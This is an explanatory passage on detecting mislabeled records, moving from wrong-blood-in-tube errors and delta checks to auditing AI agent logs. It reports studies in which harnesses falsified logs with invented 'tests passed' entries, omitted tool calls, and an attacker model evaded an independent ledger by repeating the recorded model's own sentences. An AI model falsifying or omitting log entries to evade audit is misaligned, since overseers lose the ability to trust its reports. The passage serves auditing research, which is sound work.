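A rule can also reduce errors by making people more careful. Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town began asking for second samples in April 2023, but didn't strictly enforce the request. When a sample arrived from a new patient, the blood bank called the doctor and explained why it wanted another. According to ISBT's *Implementing a check sample (second sample) policy in Groote Schuur Hospital*, the error rate fell from one in 2,000 samples to one in 18,000 by December 2024, mostly because of greater awareness among staff. This explanation is plausible, because a check that only found more of the existing errors would have raised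 the recorded rate.

### Scanners and printed labels

With electronic patient identification, a staff member scans the barcode on the patient's wristband and a bedside printer produces the label, so nobody has to copy a name or number by hand.

The results of two large studies seem to conflict on whether this prevents wrong blood in tube. In 2019 the BEST Collaborative, the international research group that also assembled the series of 331 errors, published a study of more than two million samples. It compared 16 hospitals that identified patients by hand with four that used electronic identification for some or all samples. The UK audit of October 2022 compared 21 sites that wrote all their labels and request forms by hand with four that produced both electronically.

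| | By hand | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| BEST: wrong blood, as detected | 1 in 10,110 | 1 in 35,806 |
| BEST: wrong blood, after correction | 1 in 3,046 | 1 in 14,606 |
| UK audit: samples rejected for labeling faults | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| UK audit: wrong blood | 1 in 9,268 | 1 in 1,600 |

The BEST researchers corrected their figures for repeat samples and for errors that went unnoticed because both patients had the same blood group. With or without these corrections, errors were several times rarer at the hospitals with electronic identification. In the UK audit, however, the electronic sites had fewer than half as many faulty labels but almost six times the rate of samples containing the wrong patient's blood.

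The audit's last row is based on only 15 errors, 11 at the electronic sites and four at the others. One electronic site had six of the 11. According to the audit, there were too few sites to draw conclusions, and it did not record whether each label was printed or handwritten. It gives little reason to think that scanners cause errors, but it shows that sites with excellent labels can still have many samples containing the wrong patient's blood.

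A scanner copies the details on a wristband accurately, but it doesn't establish whose blood goes into the tube. It should nearly eliminate missing birth dates and illegible names wherever staff use it. It prevents one patient's blood from being labeled with another's details only if staff scan the wristband on the patient's arm, draw the blood, and label the tube before doing anything else.

In 43 of the errors that Dunbar and Kaufman studied, staff had an electronic system but ignored it or used it incorrectly. Some scanned a wristband or barcode that wasn't attached to the patient, or drew the blood at a different time from the scan. In seven other cases, the system itself had limitations. For example, one device kept the previous patient's details after a nurse abandoned a collection.

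A computer also makes it easy to pick the wrong name from a list. *Errors Related to Information Technology (IT)* (Rowley, Rahimi and Davies, 2026) counts 344 of SHOT's wrong-blood reports for 2025 as related to computer systems. Staff selected the wrong patient on the screen in 88 cases, the most common cause, and used the system incorrectly in another 45. But 125 of the 344 were included because a computer system could have prevented the error if the hospital had installed it or staff had used it.

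SHOT's *Chapter 16a Wrong Blood in Tube WBIT 2025 supplementary information* separates handwritten from electronic labels. Outside maternity care, staff chose the wrong patient on the screen in 46 cases, then wrote the label by hand in 32 of them. The wrong name on a handwritten label can therefore come from an electronic record.

Of the 932 reports for 2025 that describe the labeling method, 128 (14%) involved electronic labels. We can't tell from this whether electronic labels are safer, because SHOT doesn't know what share of all samples had them.

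Other evidence suggests that scanners help, though perhaps not everywhere. Dunbar and colleagues found that the odds of an error in emergency departments with electronic identification were about a third of those in emergency departments without it. On wards the odds were a little under half, but this result was not quite statistically significant. They found no clear effect in outpatient clinics, where errors are rare.

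*Effect of Positive Patient Identification on Wrong Blood in Tube Errors* (Huq Ronny, Harach and Herman) reports that a Philadelphia hospital had 41 confirmed errors in 126,487 samples before it introduced barcodes and one in 41,808 afterwards. The rate of suspected errors, which the laboratory couldn't confirm by comparing blood groups, fell much less, from about one in 1,290 samples (98 errors) to one in 1,670 (25 errors). If many of the suspected errors were real, the barcodes reduced errors by less than the confirmed cases suggest.

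Hospitals that use scanners may also find fewer of their errors. American and British guidelines waive the second sample for new patients where staff identify patients electronically, which removes one chance to notice a mistake. Dunbar and Kaufman suggest that such hospitals could require the second sample anyway.

### Why laboratories reject tubes with small faults

In the audit, 179 UK laboratory sites rejected 23,584 samples in one month because of their labels, and the overall rejection rate was 4.4%. About a third of the rejected samples had details on the tube that didn't match the form, and 16% lacked one of the patient's main identifiers. Almost all the sites described their policy as "zero tolerance", although some allowed corrections for samples that were hard to replace, such as those from newborn babies.

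A laboratory may reject a sample over one wrong digit in a date of birth, because the mistake suggests that whoever labeled the tube was careless or interrupted and may also have confused two patients. The patient then has to give blood again, and treatment may be late.

The BEST researchers tested this by having 18 laboratories determine the blood group of 2,844 samples that those laboratories had rejected for labeling faults. One in 71 contained the wrong patient's blood, or one in 28 after correcting for mix-ups that went undetected because the blood groups matched. The uncorrected rate was about 140 times the rate for samples from hospitals that identified patients by hand. Grimm and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that badly labeled samples are 40 times as likely to show a blood group discrepancy.

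Even on the corrected figure, about 27 of every 28 rejected samples came from the right patient. Laboratories reject them all because they can't tell from the label which sample came from the wrong patient, and drawing a new sample is a small burden compared with an incompatible transfusion. Allowing the ward to correct the label would remove the warning without changing the blood in the tube, as the midwife's correction nearly did.

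The one-in-71 figure averages over many kinds of fault, so it doesn't justify rejecting samples for every kind. The audit questions the value of rejecting samples for a missing signature on the tube or form, which accounted for 2,787 rejections. Few large laboratories can identify a staff member from a signature.

Printed labels may also make this kind of inspection less useful. Someone labeling tubes by hand in a hurry may leave out a date or miscopy a number, which gives the laboratory a reason to reject the sample. If they instead scan another patient's loose wristband, the printer will produce a complete, legible label for the wrong patient, and the laboratory will have to rely on the blood group to catch the error.

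## How much a correlation check can catch

A blood group check misses a mislabeled tube when both patients have the same group, so its miss rate depends on how common each group is. The same calculation gives the miss rate for a check on any fixed attribute of a record, including a field in a tool output.

### The chance that a swap passes

Suppose a fraction *p*₁ of patients has the first blood group, *p*₂ the second, and so on. A tube carries one patient's name but holds the blood of another patient, picked at random. The named patient has the first group with probability *p*₁, and so does the other patient, so both have it with probability *p*₁². Adding the same term for every group gives the chance that the swap goes unnoticed:

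*P*(pass) = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

If 45% of patients have group O, 40% group A, 11% group B and 4% group AB, this is

0.2025 + 0.1600 + 0.0121 + 0.0016 = 0.3762

The check catches about 62% of random swaps and misses the other 38%. The miss rate varies widely with the blood group of the patient named on the tube. It is 45% for a group O patient but only 4% for a group AB patient.

The formula also gives an estimate of undetected errors. If a hospital detects 62 swaps by blood group alone, about 100 probably took place. The BEST researchers used this kind of correction to estimate how many swaps hospitals had missed.

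A second attribute helps most if it is unrelated to the first. Sex is unrelated to blood group, and half of random swaps pass a sex check if men and women are equally common, so the chance of passing both checks is 0.3762 × 0.5, or about 19%. Backup size and duration, by contrast, are related: large backups take longer than small ones, so comparing the durations of two backups adds little once a reader has compared their sizes.

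An attribute that nearly always has the same value is almost useless for catching swaps. If backups finish normally on 98% of nights, comparing completion status misses 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96%, of random swaps.

### Sex checks and genotype matching

Gene activity studies illustrate these numbers well because the data contain clues about who each sample came from. Many of the data sets are public, so outsiders can check the labels years later.

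Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, checked the sex labels of 4,160 human samples from 70 data sets against the activity of three genes, one active only in women and two active only in men. In 83 samples (2%), the gene activity did not match the label. These samples came from 32 of the data sets (46%). A later and broader analysis, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, also estimates that 2% of human samples are labeled with the wrong sex, and finds at least one such sample in 52% of studies.

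A sex check cannot detect a swap between two women. Grinberg (2015), in *Highlight report*, notes that the check exposes about half of all mix-ups when a data set has similar numbers of men and women, as the formula predicts. Doubling the 2% to estimate that 4% of samples belong to somebody else may overstate the figure, because some of the 83 may be the right person's sample with the sex typed in wrongly, and those errors don't imply an equal number of undetected mix-ups.

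Toker and colleagues could tell an error in the list from a mixed-up sample in one case, where four laboratories had analyzed brain samples from the same group of people. If the shared list had given someone the wrong sex, every laboratory's data for that person would have contradicted it. Instead, one laboratory had one mismatch and another had five, all for different people. The other laboratories' samples from those people matched the list, so somebody had probably mixed up the tubes.

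Genotype matching is a far stronger test, but it requires both gene activity and DNA data for each subject. People and animals differ at many known places in their DNA, called markers, and some of these differences strongly affect how active a nearby gene is. A program can therefore predict a subject's markers from gene activity and compare the prediction with the markers read directly from DNA. Westra, Franke and colleagues published such a method, MixupMapper, in 2011.

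Broman, Keller and colleagues (2015), in *Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data*, used this approach on a cross of more than 500 mice and found that 18% of the DNA samples were mixed up. In such a cross, a marker has three possible forms, which a quarter, a half and a quarter of the animals are expected to have. The chance that a random swap passes at one marker is

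0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375

One marker therefore identifies a sample no better than a blood group identifies a person. But with 20 independent markers, the chance of a coincidental match falls to 0.375²⁰, or about three in a billion. Predictions from gene activity are sometimes wrong, so a real program has to allow for a few mismatches, which raises that chance somewhat.

With so many markers, a program can also work out whose sample it has, which a sex check can't do. This helps when one mistake affects many samples. Simply Statistics' *Sample mix-ups in datasets from large studies are more common* (2012) describes an example from a talk by Broman, in which whoever was filling the tubes seems to have skipped one sample, so that more than 50 samples were off by one. Genotype matching can show that each of these samples belongs to the next label along, whereas a sex check would flag only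 some of them.

Researchers can combine both tests with other data. In *Molecular states during acute COVID-19 reveal distinct etiologies of long-term sequelae*, the researchers compared samples by sex and by genotype. When those comparisons were inconclusive, they looked for a sample whose antibody levels didn't fit those in the same patient's earlier and later samples. They worked out most of the correct labels, even where several mix-ups overlapped, and discarded the samples they couldn't identify.

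The 18% in Broman's mice is far above the usual rate. *Idéfix*, which describes a method for finding mix-ups in collections of research samples, cites an average of 3% for genetic research data and 0.01% to 0.1% for diagnostic laboratories. It explains that research projects usually have looser controls.

### When the two subjects resemble each other

The formula assumes that the two subjects in a swap are unrelated. In practice, people confuse patients in neighbouring beds or with the same surname, and programs confuse servers with similar names. If such subjects have more in common than two picked at random, more swaps pass the check than the formula predicts. For example, checking a patient's sex can't catch a swap between two patients on a gynaecology ward, because both are female.

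For relatives, the effect is easy to calculate. Take a marker with two equally common variants, so that a quarter, a half and a quarter of people have its three forms, as with the mice. Two siblings have a one in four chance of inheriting the same copies from both parents, in which case they always match. They have a one in two chance of sharing one parent's copy, and then they match half the time. In the remaining quarter of cases they share neither copy and match as often as strangers do:

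0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.375 ≈ 0.594

A swap between siblings therefore passes at one marker 59% of the time, compared with 37.5% for strangers. With 20 markers the chance is about three in 100,000, roughly ten thousand times the chance for strangers. More markers would solve the problem for siblings, but not for identical twins, who match at practically all of them.

Engineers often build many servers from one template, so the machines share an operating system, a disk size and table names. Comparing all of these would produce many matches but provide almost no protection against one server being swapped for another. Comparing a single value unique to each machine, such as a serial number, would give more protection.

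Whether a size comparison catches an error also depends on how the error arose. Suppose a tool fetches a list of servers sorted by backup size, and the sizes slip down by one row. Each server then gets the figure of its nearest neighbour in size, and a size comparison is least likely to catch that swap.

### Delta checks

Most laboratory results, unlike blood groups, change from day to day, so a delta check on them needs a limit on how much change is acceptable.

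*Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020) traces the delta check to Nosanchuk and Gottman, who proposed it in 1974 to find misidentified samples. Ladenson then used a computer to compare patients' results with their earlier ones. If a patient's result has changed by more than a set limit, the laboratory holds it until someone has reviewed it. The limit can apply to the difference itself, the percentage change, or either of these divided by the time between the samples.

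One way to set the limit starts from how much a healthy person's results vary. If CV*ᵢ* is the normal variation within one person and CV*ₐ* is the imprecision of the measurement, both in percent, the limit is

limit = *k* · √2 · √(CV*ₐ*² + CV*ᵢ*²)

The √2 is there because both the old and the new result vary. With *k* = 2.58, the limit is 4.4% for sodium and 22% for glucose, and a stable person should exceed it about 1% of the time.

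Hospital patients are seldom stable. When Hong and colleagues applied these limits to inpatients at a hospital in Seoul, 3.5% of sodium results and 35% of glucose results exceeded them. Illness, meals and drips all change a patient's glucose, and a glucose check that flags about a third of results is no use for finding swapped tubes.

A good test for catching mislabeled samples varies little within one person and a lot between people. Sodium meets only the first condition, because the body keeps it within a narrow range in nearly everyone. In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) tried limits for 18 measurements on 12 real mislabeling errors from a hospital near Barcelona. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, exposed 10 of the 12 errors, potassium six, sodium five and glucose three.

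Together, the limits caught all 12 errors. But Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro had set each limit so that 10% of ordinary results would exceed it. With five independent tests of this kind, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of ordinary samples would exceed at least one limit. The true figure is lower because the results tend to be correlated. The laboratory's staff had also already noticed all 12 errors, so these were probably easier to detect than average.

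#### Models that weigh several tests at once

Several small changes together can be more suspicious than one large change. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, explains that the relationships among results can reveal a mix-up even when each result is within its limits. Since 2018, researchers have trained machine learning models to recognize these patterns.

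Real swaps of blood samples are too rare to train a model on, so researchers simulate them. Rosenbaum and Baron, at Massachusetts General Hospital, took results from patients who had the same 11 blood tests twice within 36 hours and exchanged some of the later results between patients. G2 Intelligence's *AI May Cut ‘Wrong Blood in Tube’ Errors* (2018) reports that the best model had an area under the curve of 0.97. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen swapped sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best single tests, creatinine and urea, scored 0.84.

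With the limit set to catch 80% of the swaps, the creatinine check raised false alarms on 26% of correct samples and the urea check on 34%, compared with 4% for the model.

Models can also outperform people at this task. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) describes a comparison by Christopher-John Farrell in which half the samples were swapped. The best of eight models judged 92% of the samples correctly, while 50 laboratory professionals averaged 78%. When Farrell later let staff review and overrule a model's predictions, accuracy fell towards that of people working alone.

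Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) used more realistic swaps in a German study, *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*. They started with 799,721 samples from one hospital, kept those with a complete blood count, and left out patients who had recently had a transfusion, since donated blood changes the count. They paired each sample with the same patient's previous one if it was no more than 30 days old. To simulate errors, they exchanged the newer samples of patients on the same ward on the same day until about half the pairs were wrong. A nurse is most likely to confuse patients like these, who may also have similar illnesses.

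The model's only inputs were the differences between the two blood counts. Sürmeli and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines the share of swaps it detected with the share of its alarms that were real. Their abstract gives an F1 above 90% for three values, but in the detailed results the best three (hemoglobin, the average size of the red cells, and how much that size varies) scored 89.8% in development and 89.6% on later samples. Using all nine values raised the score only to 92.8%.

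Cell size works well because it changes slowly in one person and differs between people. The swaps the model missed were probably between patients with similar blood test results.

### Why most alarms are false

An F1 of 90% on the German test data, where half the pairs were wrong, means that roughly nine alarms in ten were correct. But in a real hospital, nearly all the samples are right, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct ones.

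Suppose one record in 1,000 has the wrong label, and a check catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct records. Among 100,000 records:

- 100 have the wrong label, and the check flags 80 of them.
- 99,900 are correct, and the check flags 999 of them.

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms, or about 7%, are real. In general, if *e* is the share of records with errors, *s* the share of errors caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

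share of alarms that are real = *s* · *e* / (*s* · *e* + *f* · (1 − *e*))

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%. Catching more of the errors would hardly help, because even if the check caught all 100, only 9% of its alarms would be real.

The published results look very different when compared on the same basis. In this table, each model catches 80% of the errors. The formula gives the last column, the false-alarm rates for the German models, and the error rate behind the first model's published figure.

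| Model | False alarms | Error rate in the study | Real alarms in the study | Real alarms at 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbaum and Baron, 11 tests | 4% | about 5% | 52% | 2% |
| Sürmeli and colleagues, three values | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.75% | 1.9% |
| Sürmeli and colleagues, eight values | 1.7% | 0.5% | 19% | 4.5% |

Rosenbaum and Baron's model seems by far the best in the fourth column only because their test data contained so many errors. The German researchers assumed a more realistic rate of five errors in 1,000, partly because an earlier study had estimated that hospitals miss almost three swaps for every one they detect. At that rate, their three-value model would have an F1 of only about 16%. They doubt that such models are ready for use, since staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

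Rosenbaum and Baron also ran their model on live results, and it flagged 217 samples. According to Lorde and colleagues, they looked up the records of 23 of the patients and found that most of the changes had an ordinary explanation, such as dialysis.

A stricter limit makes each alarm more likely to be real but misses more errors. When Sürmeli and colleagues set the limit so that the eight-value model caught half the swaps instead of 80%, the share of alarms that were real rose from 19% to 42%.

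*A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023) describes a live test of this approach by Farrell and colleagues in Sydney. Over 22 weeks, their model scored 38,187 blood counts that had already passed the laboratory's usual checks. Each week, the team compared the blood groups and other red cell markers of the five most suspicious samples with those of the patients' previous samples. Of the 110 flagged samples, 12 (10.9%) contained the wrong patient's blood.

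These were real errors that the hospital would otherwise have missed, so they are better evidence than a simulation. The test doesn't measure what share of errors the model catches, because nobody examined the other 38,077 samples. Farrell explains on the Clinical Chemistry Podcast (*A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, 2023) that an earlier model had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity in simulations, but only 3% of its alarms would have been real in practice, where about three samples in 10,000 are wrong. Farrell's team also proposes a stricter limit that would flag four samples in 10,000. About 60% of those alarms would be real, but this estimate is based on few errors.

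A second, unrelated check can help separate real errors from false alarms. In the example with 1,079 alarms, comparing blood groups would confirm about 50 of the 80 real errors, with hardly any false alarms, because blood groups rarely change. The other 1,029 alarms would still include about 30 real errors, in which the two patients share a blood group. The Sydney team used extra red cell markers to tell such patients apart.

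The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what people have to do about each one. Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia wanted about one alarm in five to be real, according to Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025). The hospital's researchers report that their model achieved this on simulated data with a realistic error rate, while missing few or no swapped blood samples. They also ran it on old records from before and after the hospital introduced barcode scanning. The model flagged clearly fewer suspected swaps after the change, which suggests that many of its alarms had been about real errors.

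### The backup example

A delta check that raises an alarm whenever a backup's size changes by more than 20% would easily catch the engineer's drop from 1,930 GB to 412 GB.

For a quantity like size, the chance that a random swap passes is the share of other subjects whose values fall within the limit. If a company has 40 databases and three of the other 39 have backups within 20% of 1,930 GB, about 8% of random swaps pass. A wider limit would cause fewer false alarms when someone deletes an archive, but let more swaps through.

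The check fails if staging is a fresh, full copy of production, because the two backups will be almost the same size. Comparing the number of tables or customers won't help either. The engineer needs to check something that copying doesn't carry over, such as the server's identifier, or something that soon goes out of date in the copy, such as the time of the latest customer order, since only production keeps receiving orders.

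A delta check can also miss an error that has lasted for some time. If the configuration file has pointed to staging for a week, the previous receipt also describes staging, so 412 GB looks normal beside last night's 410 GB. The check raises an alarm on the first night, then not again until somebody corrects the file and the size jumps back to 1,930 GB. A hurried engineer might mistake that correction for an error. Comparing each backup with several weeks of earlier ones would make the change easier to understand.

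False alarms are a small problem for one database. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the engineer would look into about four a year, and if one receipt in 1,000 had a wrong label, a real error would turn up roughly every three years. At the same rates, a company whose agents produce 10,000 receipts a day would get about 100 false alarms a day, catch eight real errors and miss two. It would need a quick second check before involving a person.

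### Swaps that somebody chooses

All of these rates are for accidental swaps, and they hold only if the cause of the swap was unrelated to the attribute being compared. Someone who swaps records on purpose can choose a replacement that will pass the check.

Suppose a dishonest employee wants to replace a patient's blood sample and can pick from the tubes of ten other patients. If the patient has group O, each tube has a 45% chance of matching, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%. Even for a patient with the rare group AB, that chance is about 34%. The blood group check that catches 62% of accidents would catch very few of these swaps, because the employee would go ahead only with a tube that matched.

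An operator could hide a failed production backup even more easily by having the tool return the details of a successful backup from two nights earlier. That backup is the right size, comes from the right server and may carry a genuine signature. A model trained on random swaps gives no protection here, because it learned to detect large differences and this record has almost none.

The error rate in the false-alarm formula doesn't carry over to deliberate swaps either, because accidents happen at a fairly steady rate, while people cheat when they have something to gain. A receipt for a backup that somebody badly needed to succeed therefore deserves more suspicion than average. A check is harder to defeat if the person making the swap doesn't know which attribute the reader will compare, or if no other record has the same value for that attribute. Twenty genetic markers are enough to distinguish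 almost everyone, but different backups can have the same size.

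## Comparing the log with a record kept by someone else

A delta check compares an entry in a log with earlier entries in the same log, so whoever controls the log can write both sides of the comparison. A company likewise controls its own accounts, which is why auditors ask its bank for a separate statement. For an agent, the equivalent of the bank is a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

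### What agent frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues looked for such a record in sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A language model read each framework's source code and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and one of these computed a checksum over its own log. The other thirteen kept no such log. A model from another company judged all sixteen again and also found no record that an outsider could check. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

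A checksum of this sort gives an outsider little assurance that a log is accurate, since even a hash chain can verify when the log is false. Dai and colleagues had a harness falsify the logs of 28 runs, and the hash chain verified in all of them. In 14 of those runs, the harness added a claim that the agent had rerun the tests and that all had passed. Claude Sonnet 5 later read those 14 logs to work out what had happened, and each time it quoted the invented entry as the agent's own report.

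### Tool calls missing from the log

Entries can also go missing when nobody has tampered with the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call per turn. In one run, the model sent three calls in a single reply. SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The entries it did save were all true, but they gave no sign that any were missing.

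Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs that used GPT-5.5. Of the 412 tool calls the model sent, 37 (9%) were missing from the saved records. The model had sent 21 of these alongside other calls, and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining two.

These gaps make the log incomplete without compromising the integrity of its entries. If SWE-agent signed its records, every signature would verify. A signed count of the entries would also be correct, because the harness would count only the entries it had written.

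The harm in these cases was limited because SWE-agent had refused the calls it left out of its records. The records still showed what the agent did, but not everything it tried to do, which matters to someone investigating whether an agent attempted something forbidden. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and SWE-agent had written nearly all of those 33.

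### What a careful reader notices

Readers might still spot a false entry in a log through some inconsistency. To measure how often they do, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records of programming runs and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Each reader then saw one version at a time and judged whether somebody had altered it.

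| Reader | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% overstates how well it detects changes, because the model also flagged about two in five of the unaltered records. Claude did best overall but missed half of the changes.

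The same models were much better at the task people usually give them, finding the fault in the program the agent was fixing. They identified it in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude described 87% of the passages it cited this way, when only 69% qualified. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%.

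Claude and DeepSeek also couldn't reliably detect when the harness had left something out. Dai and colleagues gave them the 14 records that lacked the model's reply and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude labeled seven of them unfaithful, but also five of 13 honest records. DeepSeek labeled eight unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records. Newer models will probably detect more inconsistencies, but a record with a clean omission may not contain any.

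### Reading two records against each other

Dai and colleagues therefore kept a ledger outside the harness, at two points that no harness can avoid: it has to call the model, and it has to act on the computer. They compared this ledger with the harness's record as follows:

1. A proxy, a program that all traffic between harness and model must pass through, stores every request and reply. Another program logs each process that starts and each file that changes. The harness can't edit either log.
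2. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
3. The script looks for each unit of the model traffic in the harness's record. Any unit it can't find is a possible omission.
4. It then looks for each unit of the harness's record in the ledger. Any unit it can't find is a possible invention or rewrite.
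5. It discards differences that have a known innocent cause. For example, a harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the proxy can't have seen it.

If *L* is the set of units in the ledger and *R* the set in the record, step 3 finds *L* − *R* and step 4 finds *R* − *L*. Suppose the ledger holds *a*, *b* and *c*, and the record holds *a*, *c* and *d*. Both have three units, so comparing the counts would not show that they differ. Step 3 finds that *b* is missing from the record, and step 4 finds that *d* is missing from the ledger.

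The exemptions in step 5 depend on a unit's position in the record, not its wording. Otherwise, someone could hide an invented entry by copying the exempt wording.

### How well the ledger worked

In the most convincing test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before making any records. They ran three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5 and altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison exposed 64 of the 66 alterations. One of the two it missed made a failed test appear to have passed. That change was in the run's last tool output, which never reaches the proxy.

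The search for invented entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15, all from SWE-agent, and all 15 did lack tool calls. It missed four other SWE-agent records with such gaps, so it was somewhat worse at finding these natural omissions (15 of 19) than the planted ones (29 of 30).

An earlier test covered records from five harnesses that Dai and colleagues had not used when writing most of the rules. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is harder to judge. With only the exemptions chosen in advance, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of last tool outputs. After the researchers extended the exemptions, it still flagged only one. Setting up such a comparison for a new harness will probably require similar adjustments.

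Dai and colleagues later tested two more harnesses under the rules fixed in advance, bringing the totals to 116 of 122 alterations found and no false alarms on 140 records. Having no false alarms in 140 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, if one record in 1,000 were falsified, only about one alarm in 20 would be real. Each alarm points to a particular entry, so a person can check it quickly.

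The researchers also tested the rules against an attacker who knew them. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and had it try to add one false entry to each of 50 records. All 34 attempts with new text failed. The other 16 repeated a sentence that the recorded model had written elsewhere in the run, and all of them succeeded because a repeated unit is already in *L*. The researchers then changed the rule so that each ledger entry could account for only one piece of the model's text. They told the attacker about the change, and all 50 of its new attempts failed. However, the stricter rule flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

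All of this assumes that the operator, who runs the ledger, is honest. The model's supplier may keep its own copy of every call, which can be used to check the operator's record. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 calls, and each was identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses they added later, the supplier returned only about three quarters of the copies.

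The proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond. The ledger needs only slightly more data than the record it checks, but the researchers' version took up 2.8 times as much space because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

### Two histories that leave the same records

Zhao gives a short proof that better readers or software can't make up for a missing second record. In the proof, an auditor tests a claim about an agent and may answer "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao calls the auditor's rule sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

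If a claim is true in one possible history and false in another, but both leave exactly the same records, the rule must give the same answer for both because its input is the same. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so the only answer left is "undecidable".

An agent that writes its own log creates this situation whenever it can leave something out. In one history, it sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and doesn't log it. Both histories produce the same log and the same signatures, so signing the log, chaining it or giving its hash to an outsider can't justify the answer "supported".

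Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao first makes the claim precise: before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the file. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway each write a log relevant to this claim. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

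- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient, the file and the approval. That email followed the policy, but the claim covers every email in March.
- For another, the agent logged that a user had clicked to confirm, and the gateway delivered the email, but the approval server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this single email contradicts the claim.
- For a third, the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The missing approval may never have existed or may have disappeared with the log, so the auditor can't decide.
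- Finally, the agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account.

The gateway's log proves that a fourth email left the firm, but not that the agent sent it. The agent may have sent it outside its usual route, the agent's log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's answer is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. The suggested remedy is for the gateway to log which program sent each email.

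A single exception contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires an independent record that would have shown any exception. The proof also assumes that the independent writer records events accurately, which includes using labels that correctly describe them. The gateway correctly logged the account that sent the fourth email, but the label "the agent's account" does not reliably identify who sent it.

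### What the rules on logging require

Neither European law nor the main draft standard for agents' identities requires someone else to keep a second record. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the text of the AI Act's rule on logs, requires high-risk systems to record events that help people identify risks, monitor a product after its sale and oversee its operation. It doesn't mention signatures, a test for missing entries, or who should write the log.

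The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. These logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Recording the database's name could show that the system searched the wrong one, but only if the name comes from the database itself and not from the request.

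The draft standard comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set out how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission. An IETF working group adopted the text in September 2026 and continues it under the name AIMS. The July version, published by the IETF (2026), requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven items:

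- the agent's identity
- the person or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier for the request
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and why

The list includes neither tool outputs nor a call's detailed arguments, so a log of the backup query could meet this minimum without containing the 412 GB figure. The draft also leaves each organization to set its policy and decide what counts as compliance.

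*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own record, with a shared identifier linking the three. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's record of itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party". Another draft on the IETF website calls for evidence that reveals omissions and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. Zhao wants standards to name a second party to record each type of consequential action, and to have organizations compare the two records routinely. Nobody has to follow these proposals yet.

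### An independent writer can copy a wrong label

Suppose the company in the backup example installs a ledger like the one Dai and colleagues built. The agent asks about "production", the tool contacts the staging server because of the faulty configuration file, and the harness passes the answer to the model. The proxy and the harness both store "production, complete, 412 GB". The two-way comparison correctly finds no difference, because the harness neither omitted nor changed anything.

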